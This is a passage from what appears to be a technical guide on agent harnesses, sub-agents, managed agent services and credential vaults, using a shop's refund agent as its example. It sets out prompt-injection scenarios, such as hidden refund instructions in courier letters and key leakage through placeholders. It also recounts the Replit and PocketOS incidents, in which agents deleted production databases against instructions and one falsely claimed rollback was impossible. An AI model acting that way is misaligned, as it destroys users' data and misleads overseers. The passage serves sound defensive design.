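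If the shop has stopped settings files from loading and put its $100 refund limit in the system prompt, only the main agent will receive the limit. The shop has to repeat it in each sub-agent's definition and enforce it in the refund function.

Recent versions also let Claude start a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork has all the parent's context, but the copied history takes up part of its context window before it begins work.

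A sub-agent returns only its final message to the parent. Suppose the claims agent has 200,000 tokens of letters and splits them equally among four sub-agents. Each reads 50,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token report. The parent receives 4,000 tokens, 2% of the length of the letters, and has most of its context window left for writing the claim.

Splitting the letters also reduces rereading, because each model call includes the whole history so far. If an agent reads 5,000 tokens per step, the formula from the hand-written loop gives the following totals for one agent and for four, leaving out the instructions and tool descriptions:

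$$5{,}000 \times \frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 3.9 \text{ million}, \qquad 4 \times 5{,}000 \times \frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 0.9 \text{ million}.$$

The discount for recently processed text reduces the price difference between Anthropic's research system and a single agent. The research system still costs more, presumably because its sub-agents do far more searching in total.

The parent never receives the other 196,000 tokens. Suppose the first sub-agent reads that the courier paid $80 for a parcel in March, and the third finds an open claim for the same parcel under another reference number. Neither fact looks important by itself, so both sub-agents leave them out of their reports, and the claims agent demands the $80 again. A single agent reading all the letters might have noticed that the courier had already paid.

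An employee who reads only the main conversation sees four tasks and four short reports. The employee may not learn from those reports that a sub-agent skipped half its letters or relied on a bad source. In Anthropic's research system, human testers noticed that early agents tended to choose websites written to rank well in search engines over academic papers, a problem the automated tests had missed. The employee may see even less than the reports, because the parent agent can summarize them again in its answer.

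Anthropic suggests having sub-agents save their full results as files and return only a reference to them. The shop could have each sub-agent write a table of parcel numbers, dates and payments. Ordinary code could then find the duplicate $80 claim without any model reading the letters again.

### Which tools and permissions a sub-agent inherits

A sub-agent gets nearly all of its parent's tools unless the developer lists which ones it can use. To keep it from changing files, the developer can list only the tools for reading and searching them. Leaving out the tools for writing and editing isn't enough, because a sub-agent with a shell can still change files through commands.

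Permission modes follow less obvious rules. A developer can set a mode for each sub-agent, but the parent's mode decides whether that setting counts.

| Parent's mode | Effect of the sub-agent's own setting |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | None, because the sub-agent runs in the parent's mode |
| `plan` | The sub-agent stays in plan mode |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | It usually applies, though a sub-agent can't switch to `bypassPermissions` |

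A developer can't use the mode setting to restrict a sub-agent whose parent runs in `bypassPermissions`. A sub-agent can also have looser permissions than its parent. For example, a sub-agent set to `acceptEdits` can delete files in the working folder without the approval that its parent, in `default` mode, would need. Removing the tools is more dependable because it works in every mode. Deny rules also apply inside sub-agents, as do hooks from settings files.

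When a background sub-agent needs approval, the request appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. If the employee allows the action for the rest of the session, the permission also applies to the main agent. An employee who means to let only one sub-agent run a script may therefore give every agent in the session the same permission.

Delegation offers some protection against prompt injection. If a courier's letter contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, a sub-agent that can only read files can't carry it out, but it might repeat the instruction in its report. Claude Code labels each report as coming from a sub-agent, without the user's authority, and scans it for text that imitates the harness's own messages. The scan doesn't check whether the content is malicious, so the main agent's permission rules still have to block any refund it tries to issue because of the report.

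### Cognition's argument against multiple agents

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice one day before Anthropic described its research system. *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), by co-founder Walden Yan, describes a hypothetical case in which two sub-agents build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its task and makes a background that looks like Super Mario. The other makes a bird that doesn't move like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two.

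Giving both sub-agents the original request wouldn't be enough, because important details may be in earlier messages or tool results. Yan therefore wants agents to share their full history. Even then, every action involves unstated choices, and two agents working at the same time can't see each other's. In the shop, one sub-agent might write to the courier that a parcel was lost while another writes that it arrived late. Either letter could be reasonable given the evidence, but sending both would ruin the claim.

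Yan recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with a second model to compress the history when it gets too long, though he conceded that this compression is hard to get right. He was still arguing for this approach in September 2025, when jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* compared delegation to a game of telephone.

Anthropic's account doesn't mention Cognition, and the two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multiple agents, because these tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on separately and agents weren't yet good at coordinating. It argued for using multiple agents for research, where they can follow independent leads and condense more material than one context window can hold. Searches don't change anything, so they can't conflict the way two edits to the same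 program can.

By April 2026, Yan had partly changed his mind. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that systems with several agents now work at Cognition as long as only one makes changes and the others advise. For example, a review agent checks Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe.

The reviewer works best when it shares none of the coding agent's history, which is hard to reconcile with Yan's earlier rule. He explains that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a reviewer without the user's instructions is freer to question them. Cognition doesn't publish results for a reviewer that shares the history, so readers can't tell how large the benefit is.

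Cognition also lets a manager agent split large projects among other Devin agents, but the manager tends to give overly detailed instructions and to write them as if the other agents had its context. Yan still calls swarms, in which many agents negotiate freely, "mostly a distraction".

### Which tasks gain from more agents?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a controlled comparison, which both companies' accounts lacked. They tested five agent designs on six benchmarks with nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same tools, prompts and total computation. One of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is missing from the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench results because Anthropic had deprecated it. The table compares a single agent with the design closest to Anthropic's, a lead agent with sub-agents.

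| Task | Single agent | Lead agent with sub-agents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

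In the financial tasks, one sub-agent could study company filings while others covered the news and the effect on operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. The multi-agent version assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks.

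The web browsing result is the most relevant to Anthropic's 90.2% gain. With equal computation, sub-agents made almost no difference, which suggests that much of Anthropic's gain came from using more tokens. But the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, which is too small to test the main benefit of sub-agents, that together they can read more than fits in one context window.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to hurt. The rule is uncertain because the statistical term behind it was no longer significant once they accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark. It also doesn't explain why financial analysis improved so much while command-line tasks got worse, since single agents had nearly the same success rate on both. For the shop, it is more useful to ask whether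 the parts of a task depend on each other. Reading four folders of letters suits multiple agents because each folder can be read separately, whereas the steps of negotiating with the courier depend on each other.

More agents also need more coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a lead agent with sub-agents took 27.7. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, using more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds the lowest token use per agent at around eight agents in web development. But total token use kept rising, and the measure doesn't capture whether the software worked, so this doesn't show that eight is the best number.

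### How errors spread between agents

The most striking number in the study by Kim and colleagues is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a lead agent. It is easy to misread. The figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't count failed tasks. For those, the study divides the failure rate of several agents by that of one. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent agents on 37.0%, so the ratio is

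$$\frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} = \frac{0.630}{0.534} \approx 1.18.$$

Independent agents therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. Software joined their answers without comparing them, so nothing could catch a mistake. When a lead agent checked the reports, the failure rate fell back to almost exactly that of a single agent.

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, but based on just over 200 traces, so the proportions may differ in the larger set.

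*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists several kinds of failure, such as an agent proceeding despite an ambiguous request, failing to pass on relevant information, or approving a wrong result. In the shop, the $80 claim that two sub-agents each half noticed would be a case of information not reaching the agent that needed it.

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't remove these failures, because a badly organized group can fail even if its members are capable. Yan's experience only partly supports this. He credits better models with making some multi-agent systems practical, but Cognition also had to restrict which agents make changes and to work on how they communicate.

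Case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show two ways a group of agents making probability forecasts can become confident in a wrong answer. In one case, later agents accepted earlier evidence without checking that it had any substance. In another, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. A few cases can't show how common either problem is, but they are a reason to be careful about treating agreement between agents as confirmation.

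*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to agents that work for different owners and have private information, such as a shop's agent dealing with a courier's. It includes failures that the earlier taxonomy lacks, such as when an agent never discovers that another could have helped.

Kim and colleagues report that the ranking of designs also held on newer models they hadn't used to fit their predictions. But their main results come from models released by 2025, and the later case studies aren't controlled comparisons. A shop that uses a 2026 model should test one agent against several on its own claims, with the same token budget for both setups.

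### What supervising sub-agents requires

According to Anthropic's documentation, every message from a sub-agent in the Claude Agent SDK includes the ID of the tool call that started that sub-agent. If the shop logs these IDs, an investigator can trace a wrong claim to the sub-agent that misread a letter, then to the task it received and the employee's original request. The main conversation alone isn't enough to do this. Claude Code keeps sub-agents' transcripts in separate files and deletes them after 30 days by default, so the shop needs its own copies if a courier takes two months to answer.

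Users complained that agents in Anthropic's research system weren't finding obvious information. Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad searches, poor sources or broken tools until they added full tracing.

**Narrower authority.** A sub-agent should get only the permissions its task requires, and never more than its parent has. Grida makes the second part a rule in the specification for its own agents:

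$$\text{child's permissions} = \text{parent's permissions} \cap \text{permissions in the child's definition}.$$

The symbol $\cap$ means that the child gets only what appears in both sets. If the parent can read files and issue refunds, and the child's definition allows reading files and sending email, the child can only read files. The same rule applies to sub-agents that the child starts, and to any that they start in turn. Claude Code doesn't guarantee this, as the `acceptEdits` example shows.

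By default, Claude Code lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents up to three layers deep and limits a session to 20 running at once. It doesn't limit the total number over a session. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and recommends hard limits because an instruction in the prompt can influence the model but can't enforce a limit.

The SDK's spending cap covers the main agent and its sub-agents together. Once spending reaches the cap, Claude Code starts no more sub-agents and stops those running in the background. A developer monitoring total costs needs the `modelUsage` field, which counts every agent's tokens, because `usage` counts only the main agent's.

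Refunds need a shared budget too. If ten sub-agents can each refund up to $100 and each checks only its own history, they could pay out $1,000 on one order. The payment system has to enforce a limit on the total, as it does when a single agent issues simultaneous refunds.

An employee who presses Escape at a sub-agent's approval request denies only that action, and the sub-agent continues. Stopping the sub-agent leaves the others running. A background sub-agent can also leave a shell command running after its turn ends, so a list of active agents may not show everything still running.

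The shop therefore needs a stop command that first blocks new sub-agents, then ends the existing ones and their commands. If the whole group runs in one container, shutting down the container does most of this. The shop should also revoke the agents' access to outside services, because a job that a sub-agent started on another company's server won't end when the container shuts down.

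## Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API

A developer who uses an SDK has to keep a program running for as long as the agent works, which could be hours for a courier dispute. Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API do this for the developer. Claude Managed Agents entered public beta on April 8, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), the Italian version of the launch announcement. The Agents API followed on September 10.

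The current English version of Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, lists a price of $0.08 per hour of active running time on top of the usual token prices, so a dispute that takes three hours of running time costs an extra $0.24. OpenAI charges nothing extra for its harness, but developers pay for tokens, tools and hosted sandboxes.

### One dispute from start to finish

In both services, developers work with environments and events as well as agents and sessions. An environment is where the agent runs commands and edits files, and it includes software and network rules. Events are the messages between the session and the developer's application.

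The shop defines its claims agent and an environment once. Each evening, its software starts a session for every open dispute and sends the parcel number as the first event. The provider's harness calls the model, runs the model's commands in a sandbox and reports each step as an event. If the model calls the shop's own order lookup, the harness sends the request to the shop and waits for the result. OpenAI's *Architecture* warns that the agent can get stuck if the program that handles these requests is down.

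An employee can steer a session on either service by sending a message during the run, for example to say that the courier has already paid for the June parcels. Stopping a session is less straightforward. OpenAI warns that closing the event stream doesn't cancel the task, so an employee who closes the browser window may leave the agent running. Anthropic has an interrupt event, but according to its *Reference*, the event doesn't end workflow runs, which can have their own agent threads.

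### Why Anthropic split up the container

Anthropic's first design put the harness, the sandbox and the session history in one container, an isolated environment on a server. This was simple to build, and the harness could edit files directly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes problems with this design.

If the container failed, the session was lost, so a claims agent that had worked for three hours would have had to start again. Engineers also struggled to find out why a session was stuck. They could see only its stream of events, which looked the same whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped data or the container was offline. To learn more, they would have had to open a shell inside a container that often held a customer's data. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness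 themselves, because the harness was designed for files in its own container.

Anthropic therefore separated the three parts. The session became an append-only log outside the harness. The harness became a replaceable program that reads the log and calls the model. The sandbox became a tool that the harness calls with a name and an input, and that returns text.

Suppose the sandbox fails at 2 a.m. while the claims agent is comparing two spreadsheets.

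1. The harness's call to the sandbox fails, and the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error.
2. The model decides to try again.
3. The harness creates a new container from the same setup instructions.
4. The model runs the comparison there.

The setup instructions recreate the starting files but not necessarily the agent's later work. Anthropic says the service saves the container's state when a session goes idle, so a table the agent wrote during the current run could be lost. The model would then have to rebuild it from the commands and results in the log. A retry can also repeat an action outside the sandbox. If the failed script had already emailed the courier, the tool error might not show this, and a retry would send a second email.

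If the harness fails instead, the sandbox is unaffected. The service starts a new harness, which loads the session's log and continues from the last event. This works because the harness records events as it goes and keeps nothing important in its own memory.

A crash between an action and its log entry is still a problem. If the old harness had requested a refund but hadn't recorded the result, the new one might request it again. Anthropic's account doesn't cover how the service handles this case, so the shop's refund function still needs the idempotency key from the hand-written loop.

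The split also lets the model start without waiting for a container. In the old design, every session had to wait for one, even if the agent never ran a command. Anthropic reports that the change cut the median time to first token by roughly 60% and the 95th-percentile time by over 90%.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, against its own earlier design, and does not report the times in seconds. A 60% drop could be from 5 seconds to 2 or from 1 second to 0.4. A customer waiting in a chat would notice the first drop, but it would not matter for a dispute that the agent works on overnight.

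### Keys that the agent can use but not read

The single container also held the credentials, which exposed them to prompt injection. An attacker with a stolen token could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but Anthropic didn't want to rely on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the credentials out of the sandbox.

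According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a vault holds one end user's credentials, such as a shop's key to a courier's API. The developer names the vault when starting a session. If the agent calls an MCP server, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential. Scripts and command-line programs get a placeholder instead of the credential.

1. The agent's script reads the variable `COURIER_KEY` and gets a meaningless string.
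2. The script puts this string in a request to the courier.
3. As the request leaves the sandbox, Anthropic's service checks that the courier's address is on the list for this key and replaces the string with the real key.

If a hostile letter gets the agent to send the variable to another website, the attacker receives only the placeholder. OpenAI uses the same method in its hosted sandboxes. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a review by hi120ki, concluded that Anthropic's design rules out this kind of token theft.

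However, if a script exchanges the stored key for a temporary token, the token comes back into the sandbox in readable form. By default, Anthropic also replaces placeholders in a request's body as well as its headers, so if the courier's site has a public comment form, a manipulated agent could post the placeholder there and publish the real key. The developer can prevent this by limiting replacement to headers. For Git repositories, Anthropic configures the local copy with an access token so that the agent can upload changes. If Git stored that token in the repository's address, code in the sandbox could read it, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it avoids this.

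Code that can't read a key can still use it. Suppose the shop puts the key to its payment system in a vault and adds the payment system to the list of allowed addresses. A hidden instruction could then lead the agent to write a script that refunds $640. The placeholder would work as intended, but the request would bypass the shop's refund function, which enforces the $100 limit. The shop should keep that key on its own server and let the agent request refunds only through the function.

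Removing a key from a vault may not take effect at once either, because running sessions continue and the service refreshes their credentials only periodically. In an emergency, the shop should also cancel the key with the company that issued it.

### Network access

A vault doesn't protect customers' names and addresses, because the agent has to read them. If the sandbox has internet access, a hostile letter could lead the agent to upload them. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes allow all outbound connections by default. The developer can block them all or permit up to 100 exact host names. Each subdomain, and each host that a permitted site redirects to, needs its own entry.

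Anthropic also lets developers restrict an environment to a list of hosts. For an agent that repairs failed software builds, it suggests the list might contain only the Git host and the package registry. Even with such a short list, the agent could reach an attacker's account on the same Git host, because the list allows access to every account there.

The refund agent can avoid this risk because OpenAI lets developers run an agent with no environment. The agent then has no shell or workspace files, but it can still call the shop's order lookup and refund function.

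### When the provider updates the harness

Anthropic's main argument for a managed harness is that every harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and these go out of date. Its example is context resets, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't. On a managed service, Anthropic can remove an outdated workaround for every customer at once.

The example is milder than Anthropic's claim that an agent "breaks down" when its harness doesn't keep up with the model. The old resets wasted time but didn't stop the agent from working. This is a good reason to retest a harness with each new model, but developers can do that themselves.

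The developer also can't choose when the harness changes. Anthropic warns that "behaviors may be refined between releases" during the beta. Every request includes a dated version label, currently from April 2026, but the label doesn't freeze the harness, because the warning covers requests that include it. Developers on the Claude Agent SDK could have avoided two of the three faults of spring 2026 by staying on a February version. On the hosted service, Anthropic chooses the version, and it could change versions halfway through a dispute because a new harness can take over any session from its log.

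OpenAI promises "versioned access" to new harness features with each model launch, which might let developers stay on an older version. But it also says it continuously improves the harness, and it doesn't say in its announcement whether old versions stay unchanged. The Codex harness is open source, so developers can look for the cause of a change in behavior, but OpenAI decides what runs on its servers.

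The shop can detect large changes by running the same 20 old disputes every night. Suppose its agent normally gets 80% of them right and the results are independent. If the shop raises an alarm whenever 11 or fewer succeed, it will get a false alarm about once in 100 nights. If an update cuts the success rate to 50%, the alarm has a 75% chance of going off on the first night. A drop to 77% would probably go unnoticed for a long time.

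A managed harness is the better choice for a small team that would never have retested a harness of its own, but it is a poor fit for a company that has to prove its customers are using the same system it tested.

### Evidence that managed agents do better

In an internal test of generating structured files, Anthropic found that Managed Agents beat an ordinary prompting loop by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Anthropic doesn't give the average gain, the number of tasks or the details of the loop, which may have been very basic. In Liu and Han's programming tests, Anthropic's Claude Code harness had no reliable advantage over a minimal loop.

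The other evidence comes from customers that the two providers chose to quote. Vibecode, which builds apps from written descriptions, says its users can set up agent infrastructure at least 10 times faster. Notion says an early prototype cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes. Ciridae, whose higher evaluation score OpenAI also quotes, says its agents respond four times faster with the Agents API's sub-agents.

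Several of the reported gains are in how quickly a team built or launched a product. These are believable, because the services replace a lot of infrastructure work, but they don't show that the agents make fewer mistakes. The announcements also don't include any customer who tried a service and gave it up, so the shop can't use them to estimate its own chances of success.

### What self-hosting gives back

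Both providers let developers run the sandbox themselves. In November, Anthropic also began offering a version in which the customer runs the whole service except the model. The table adds Amazon's version and OpenAI's service to a comparison of Anthropic's options in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Arrangement | Who runs the sandbox | Who runs the harness and stores the history | Who runs the model |
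|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, standard | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | The customer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents | The customer | The customer | Anthropic or a cloud provider |
| Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock | The customer's AWS account | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI's Agents API, standard | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
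| OpenAI's Agents API with a self-hosted sandbox | The customer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Agents API without a sandbox | Nobody | OpenAI | OpenAI |

With a self-hosted sandbox, the shop chooses the hardware and software, and its own firewall controls the agent's connections. But the provider still runs the loop, compacts the history and stores the session. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* also notes that Anthropic isn't giving customers full control of the agent.

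Some of the shop's data also leaves its network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the option in May, says that files and repositories stay within the customer's perimeter, but Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic because the model needs them. When the claims agent opens a customer's letter, the text is a tool output, so it goes to Anthropic. A file stays entirely with the shop only if the agent doesn't read it and its contents don't appear in the results of the agent's commands.

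Self-hosting also creates work. On Anthropic's service, the shop has to run a program called a worker, which collects tasks from a queue, runs each tool call and returns the result. If no worker is connected, sessions wait in the queue. The shop can't attach input files or a GitHub repository to these sessions through Anthropic's API, so it has to put them in the sandbox itself. It also needs its own proxy if it wants placeholders instead of readable keys.

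On OpenAI's service, the program inside the sandbox is called `codex exec-server`, according to OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*. The developer has to start the sandbox, reconnect it after a failure, save its files and shut it down. Runloop, one of OpenAI's sandbox partners, tells developers to name each sandbox after its session, so they can trace one that keeps running after a crash. Runloop also says the service depends on an alpha release of `codex exec-server`.

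Both setups need two keys. Blaxel's *OpenAI Agents API*, a guide from another partner, describes keeping the application's key out of the sandbox and giving the sandbox a key that can only connect it to the service. Anthropic likewise tells developers to keep their API key off the machine that runs the worker, because the agent's tool calls could read it there.

Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a version on November 12 that gives customers back much more control. Customers run the server, its database and the workers, keep the credentials and session history, and decide whether requests to Claude go to Anthropic, to a cloud provider or through their own gateway. They presumably also decide when to install a new harness, which the hosted service doesn't allow.

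Customers who host Claude Managed Agents themselves have to keep the server, database and firewall rules updated and correctly configured, according to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, relays a report by The New Stack that customers get eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. Owen cites only the report's headline, so a company should check its contract. A small shop with nobody on duty at night might be unable to comply. The service is in private beta, and customers have to request access from Anthropic.

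Amazon's version is still a preview. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) reports that AWS and Anthropic announced it on December 2. AWS runs the agent and stores its memory and session history, while the agent's tools and code run in the customer's account. Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* reports that AWS doesn't share this data with Anthropic. This helps a company that already trusts AWS with its data, but the history is still on a provider's servers.

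### Who holds the log?

On Anthropic's hosted service, the log contains the agent's messages, tool calls and results, the outcome of the permission check on each built-in tool call, and a marker for each compaction. If a compaction summary drops an earlier $60 refund, the shop can still find it by downloading the full event history. This is an advantage over the encrypted compaction blocks in OpenAI's Responses API.

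Developers can reconstruct only the agent's actions from a run's log, although Anthropic says they can reconstruct the run. The event that marks the model's reasoning doesn't contain the reasoning, and Anthropic can also replace parts of a message with an empty "redacted" block. If the claims agent demands money for the wrong parcel, the shop can see which letters the agent read but not why it chose that parcel.

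According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, hosted sessions and their logs remain until the developer deletes them, though Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. The hosted service isn't eligible for Anthropic's arrangement for health data under HIPAA, a US privacy law. Unlike the hosted service, self-hosted Managed Agents qualify for Anthropic's older zero-retention arrangement, because the customer stores the transcripts. The 30-day rule for models such as Claude Fable 5.2 still applies to them.

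When the Agents API launched, OpenAI offered data residency (a commitment to keep data in a chosen region) only for the United States, so a shop that had promised to keep its customers' data in Europe couldn't use the service.

Other companies have to keep logs for a minimum period. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems in their work, which it calls deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent that screens the shop's job applicants would, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in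 certain regulated products.

The Act predates these services, so it is debatable whether a log on Anthropic's servers is under the shop's control. The shop can download and delete the log, which suggests it is. With self-hosted Managed Agents there is little doubt, because the log is in the customer's own database.

In either case, the shop should keep its own copy, because a developer who deletes old sessions to protect customers' privacy could also delete records the shop has to keep. Anthropic can export log data in the OpenTelemetry format, which many monitoring tools accept. The shop should check that the export includes the tool inputs and results. It should also store the export as carefully as the originals, because both may contain the same customer data.

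### Moving to another provider

The shop could copy its instructions to another service, but it would have to test them with the new model. It could also keep its order lookup and refund function. If they are on an MCP server, both services can call them directly. Otherwise, the shop would have to rewrite the code that receives requests and returns results. It would also have to rebuild its permission rules, network lists and schedules.

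Credentials are a less obvious obstacle. Neither provider lets the shop read back the secrets stored in a vault, so the shop needs its own copies or new keys from the courier and its other partners.

The session history is the hardest part to move. The shop can download its events from Anthropic, but OpenAI's service uses its own event format and can't resume an Anthropic session. The shop would have to summarize each open dispute in writing for the new agent, without the old model's reasoning. It would also have to export the notes the agent has built up over many sessions and test them, since a different model may use them differently. It is easier to finish open disputes on Anthropic's service and start only new ones on OpenAI's.

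Self-hosting makes the move easier in some respects. The shop would already have the full history and the credentials, and it could switch from Anthropic's API to Amazon's or Google's without changing services. Anthropic promises only a choice of where requests to Claude go, although Cornelißen describes a free choice of model provider. Anthropic's harness may not support a GPT model.

Because OpenAI's Codex harness is open source, developers could also stop using the Agents API and run Codex on their own machines. They would keep much of the agent's behavior but would have to provide the session storage and crash recovery that the API handles for them.

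## Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority

At every level, a developer can state a limit as an instruction to the model or enforce it in software. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents exceeded one or both kinds of limit. Two of the incidents affected people building their own products, and the other two began inside OpenAI.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days using it to build a web app for a database of business contacts. The app, the database and the agent were all part of Replit's platform, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a university blog that reprints a press article. Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, but when he returned to the project, the agent had deleted the database.

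The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. So was a second rule, quoted in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), to always show proposed changes before making them. No software blocked the agent from reaching the production database, which holds an app's live data, while it was doing development work.

Lemkin could read his conversation with the agent, and he published screenshots of it, but nothing alerted him before the deletion. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, but he found that it worked, according to his post in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. A user who trusted the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's rollback covers the agent's conversation as well as the database, according to a description quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, so it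 is sensible to save the conversation before restoring anything.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation is generated text like any other and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes within days. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) lists automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. The separation matters most, because it limits what the agent can access instead of relying on it to follow an instruction. Masad said it would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. That claim is fair for an agent confined to the development database, but an agent given access to the production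 database to repair a live fault can still delete the data.

### PocketOS and a token with too much power

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, in the staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing). The agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the production database. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request removed the database and all the volume's backups in nine seconds.

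The agent authorized the request with a token, a string that gives a program access to a service. It had found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage custom domain names, according to a post on bubbles.town, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation or restrict the token to one environment, and it stored the backups in the same volume as the data.

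The restriction to staging therefore existed only in the task description. Software checked only that the token was valid. Crane could read the agent's actions afterwards, but nobody could have noticed and interrupted them in nine seconds.

PocketOS first relied on a three-month-old backup. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The recovery repaired most of the damage, but it didn't change what such a token can do.

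*PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, from techyes, cautions that some details of the case are uncertain because they come from the agent's own written explanation. The deletion and the token's powers don't depend on that explanation.

### Would a better framework have helped?

A better framework might have helped PocketOS only if someone had foreseen the problem. Permission rules like those in the Claude Agent SDK can block a command that deletes a volume, but a developer who doesn't know that a domain-name token can delete volumes has little reason to write such a rule. Requiring approval for every command might have caught the deletion, though most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through. A credential vault would have helped if PocketOS had left this token out of the staging session. If the session included the token and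 could reach Railway, the vault would have supplied it for the deletion too.

With a token that could only manage domain names, the same request would have returned an error. This restriction would have worked with any harness and any model, and also if an employee had typed the wrong command. Separate backups would have limited the damage from any harmful request that still succeeded. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* likewise describes the broad access, weak approval and backup design as a bigger failure than the model's bad decision.

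The model's decision still mattered, since an agent that had stopped to ask would have done no harm. But PocketOS could only have made the model more likely to ask, whereas it could have been certain of narrowing the token's permissions or moving the backups.

Replit's case is different because it involved no stray token. Replit supplied the harness, the database and the agent's access to it, so a better harness and narrower access would both have had to come from Replit, and Lemkin could hardly have provided either himself. Crane's company could at least have asked what its token allowed, but a customer of an all-in-one platform depends on the provider to set the agent's access sensibly.

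The shop with the refund agent is in the same position as Crane. It can create a test account at its payment system and use each key to try an action that key shouldn't allow, such as changing the shop's bank details. If the attempt succeeds, the $100 check in the refund function protects less than the shop thinks.

### A long-running model and the limits of single checks

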